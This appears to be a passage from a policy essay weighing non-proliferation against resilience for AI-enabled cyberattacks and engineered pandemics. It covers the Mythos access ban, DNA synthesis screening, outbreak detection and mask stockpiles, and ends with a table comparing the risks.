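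Nobody can do that with an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 showed strong abilities of this kind about five months after the launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, performed about as well on new tests as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June (AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). So many critical flaws came to light in October that people began calling it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert treated this as the moment when the risks began to materialise, but also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working".

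Glasswing thus gave large companies a useful head start, but it was too short for many volunteers. It also let a private company decide who could defend themselves first. The US government intervened abruptly. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, recount that the government set up a voluntary review process in June, banned all access to Mythos less than two weeks later, and lifted the ban at the end of the month. They argue that a government without expertise or prepared defences may see a crackdown as its only option. If so, investing in resilience also reduces the temptation to adopt authoritarian measures.

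### Engineered pandemics

Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider Mythos a fairly easy case, because the makers of important software may have needed only a few weeks. Biological defences take much longer. An attacker needs only one working pathogen, which then copies itself, while defenders have to protect billions of people. The first Covid-19 vaccines to complete large trials won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Defenders cannot prepare a vaccine against a pathogen that an attacker has not yet designed, so an adaptation buffer is mainly useful for building defences that work against many pathogens.

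Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI supplies only information, and that a terrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They conclude that defences against ordinary bioterrorism would also work against terrorists who use AI. They are right about the kind of defence needed, but it would have to be more effective. If AI increased the number of capable attackers a hundredfold, defences would have to cut each attack's chance of success to a hundredth of its former level to keep the expected number of successful attacks the same.

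Screening is the earliest of these defences. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request against the genes of known dangerous organisms and refuse suspicious customers. This requires little surveillance of the public. But screening is still a form of non-proliferation that relies on a bottleneck, and it fails if one supplier does not screen or a laboratory has its own synthesis machine. Screening software can also miss disguised sequences. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that it had missed versions of toxins redesigned with AI, and that improved software still missed about 3 per cent of those most likely to work.

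Early detection matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, an outbreak detected 28 days earlier has 128 times fewer cases. Laboratories can look for pathogens in sewage, for example. But tests for known diseases may miss a new one, and an attacker could release a pathogen in many cities at once or choose one that spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill.

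Protective equipment is the most promising of the three, because a good mask filters the air whatever the pathogen. If each infected person would otherwise infect *R* others, an outbreak shrinks once protective measures prevent more than

1 − 1/*R*

of infections. That is two-thirds if *R* is 3, and 93 per cent if it is 15, as with measles. If a reusable mask cost $20, one for everyone in the world would cost $160 billion, about a seventh of what Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would cost every year.

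Even so, people would have to own the masks before the outbreak and wear them properly for months, including around infected relatives. Masks also would not protect crops or wild animals, which mirror bacteria might kill. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call perfect resilience to pathogens "nearly impossible". Imperfect resilience could still save most people in many pandemics and would also help against natural ones, but it cannot guarantee that civilisation would survive the worst.

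### What the choice depends on

Whether delay and resilience are enough depends on the balance between attack and defence, whether the delay lasts as long as defenders need, and whether people could recover from a single failure. The answers in the table are rough judgements.

| Danger | Who has the advantage | Could defences be ready in time? | Could people recover from one failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
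| Flaws in widely used software | Often defenders, if users install repairs | Often, with several months' warning | Usually |
| Release of a known pathogen | Attackers at first | Partly, since tests and some vaccines already exist | Probably, at great cost |
| A new pathogen designed to kill billions | Attackers | Only if general defences are built years ahead | Perhaps not |
| A superintelligence that nobody can control | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps not |

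Permanent non-proliferation would not be worthwhile for most software. It would require ever wider controls to prevent harms that people can usually repair, while a delay of several months gives defenders time to do much of the urgent work.

The case for prevention is strongest in the last two rows, where learning from a disaster may be impossible. But someone who thinks no defence will ever work still has to show that a ban could last, and few bans have a good chance of lasting even a century. Such a ban might only delay the technology, but a long delay could be very valuable in biology, where mirror bacteria may be decades away and the cost of making DNA has fallen much more slowly than the cost of AI. Ten years is enough time to stockpile masks and improve the ventilation of many buildings, whereas the five months between Mythos and GLM-5.3 would not have been.

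Resilience can also conflict with prevention. Kapoor and Narayanan want defenders everywhere to have powerful AI, partly through open-weight models, but they concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. If the danger turns out to be greater than it thought, a government can stop approving new releases but cannot recall models people have already downloaded.
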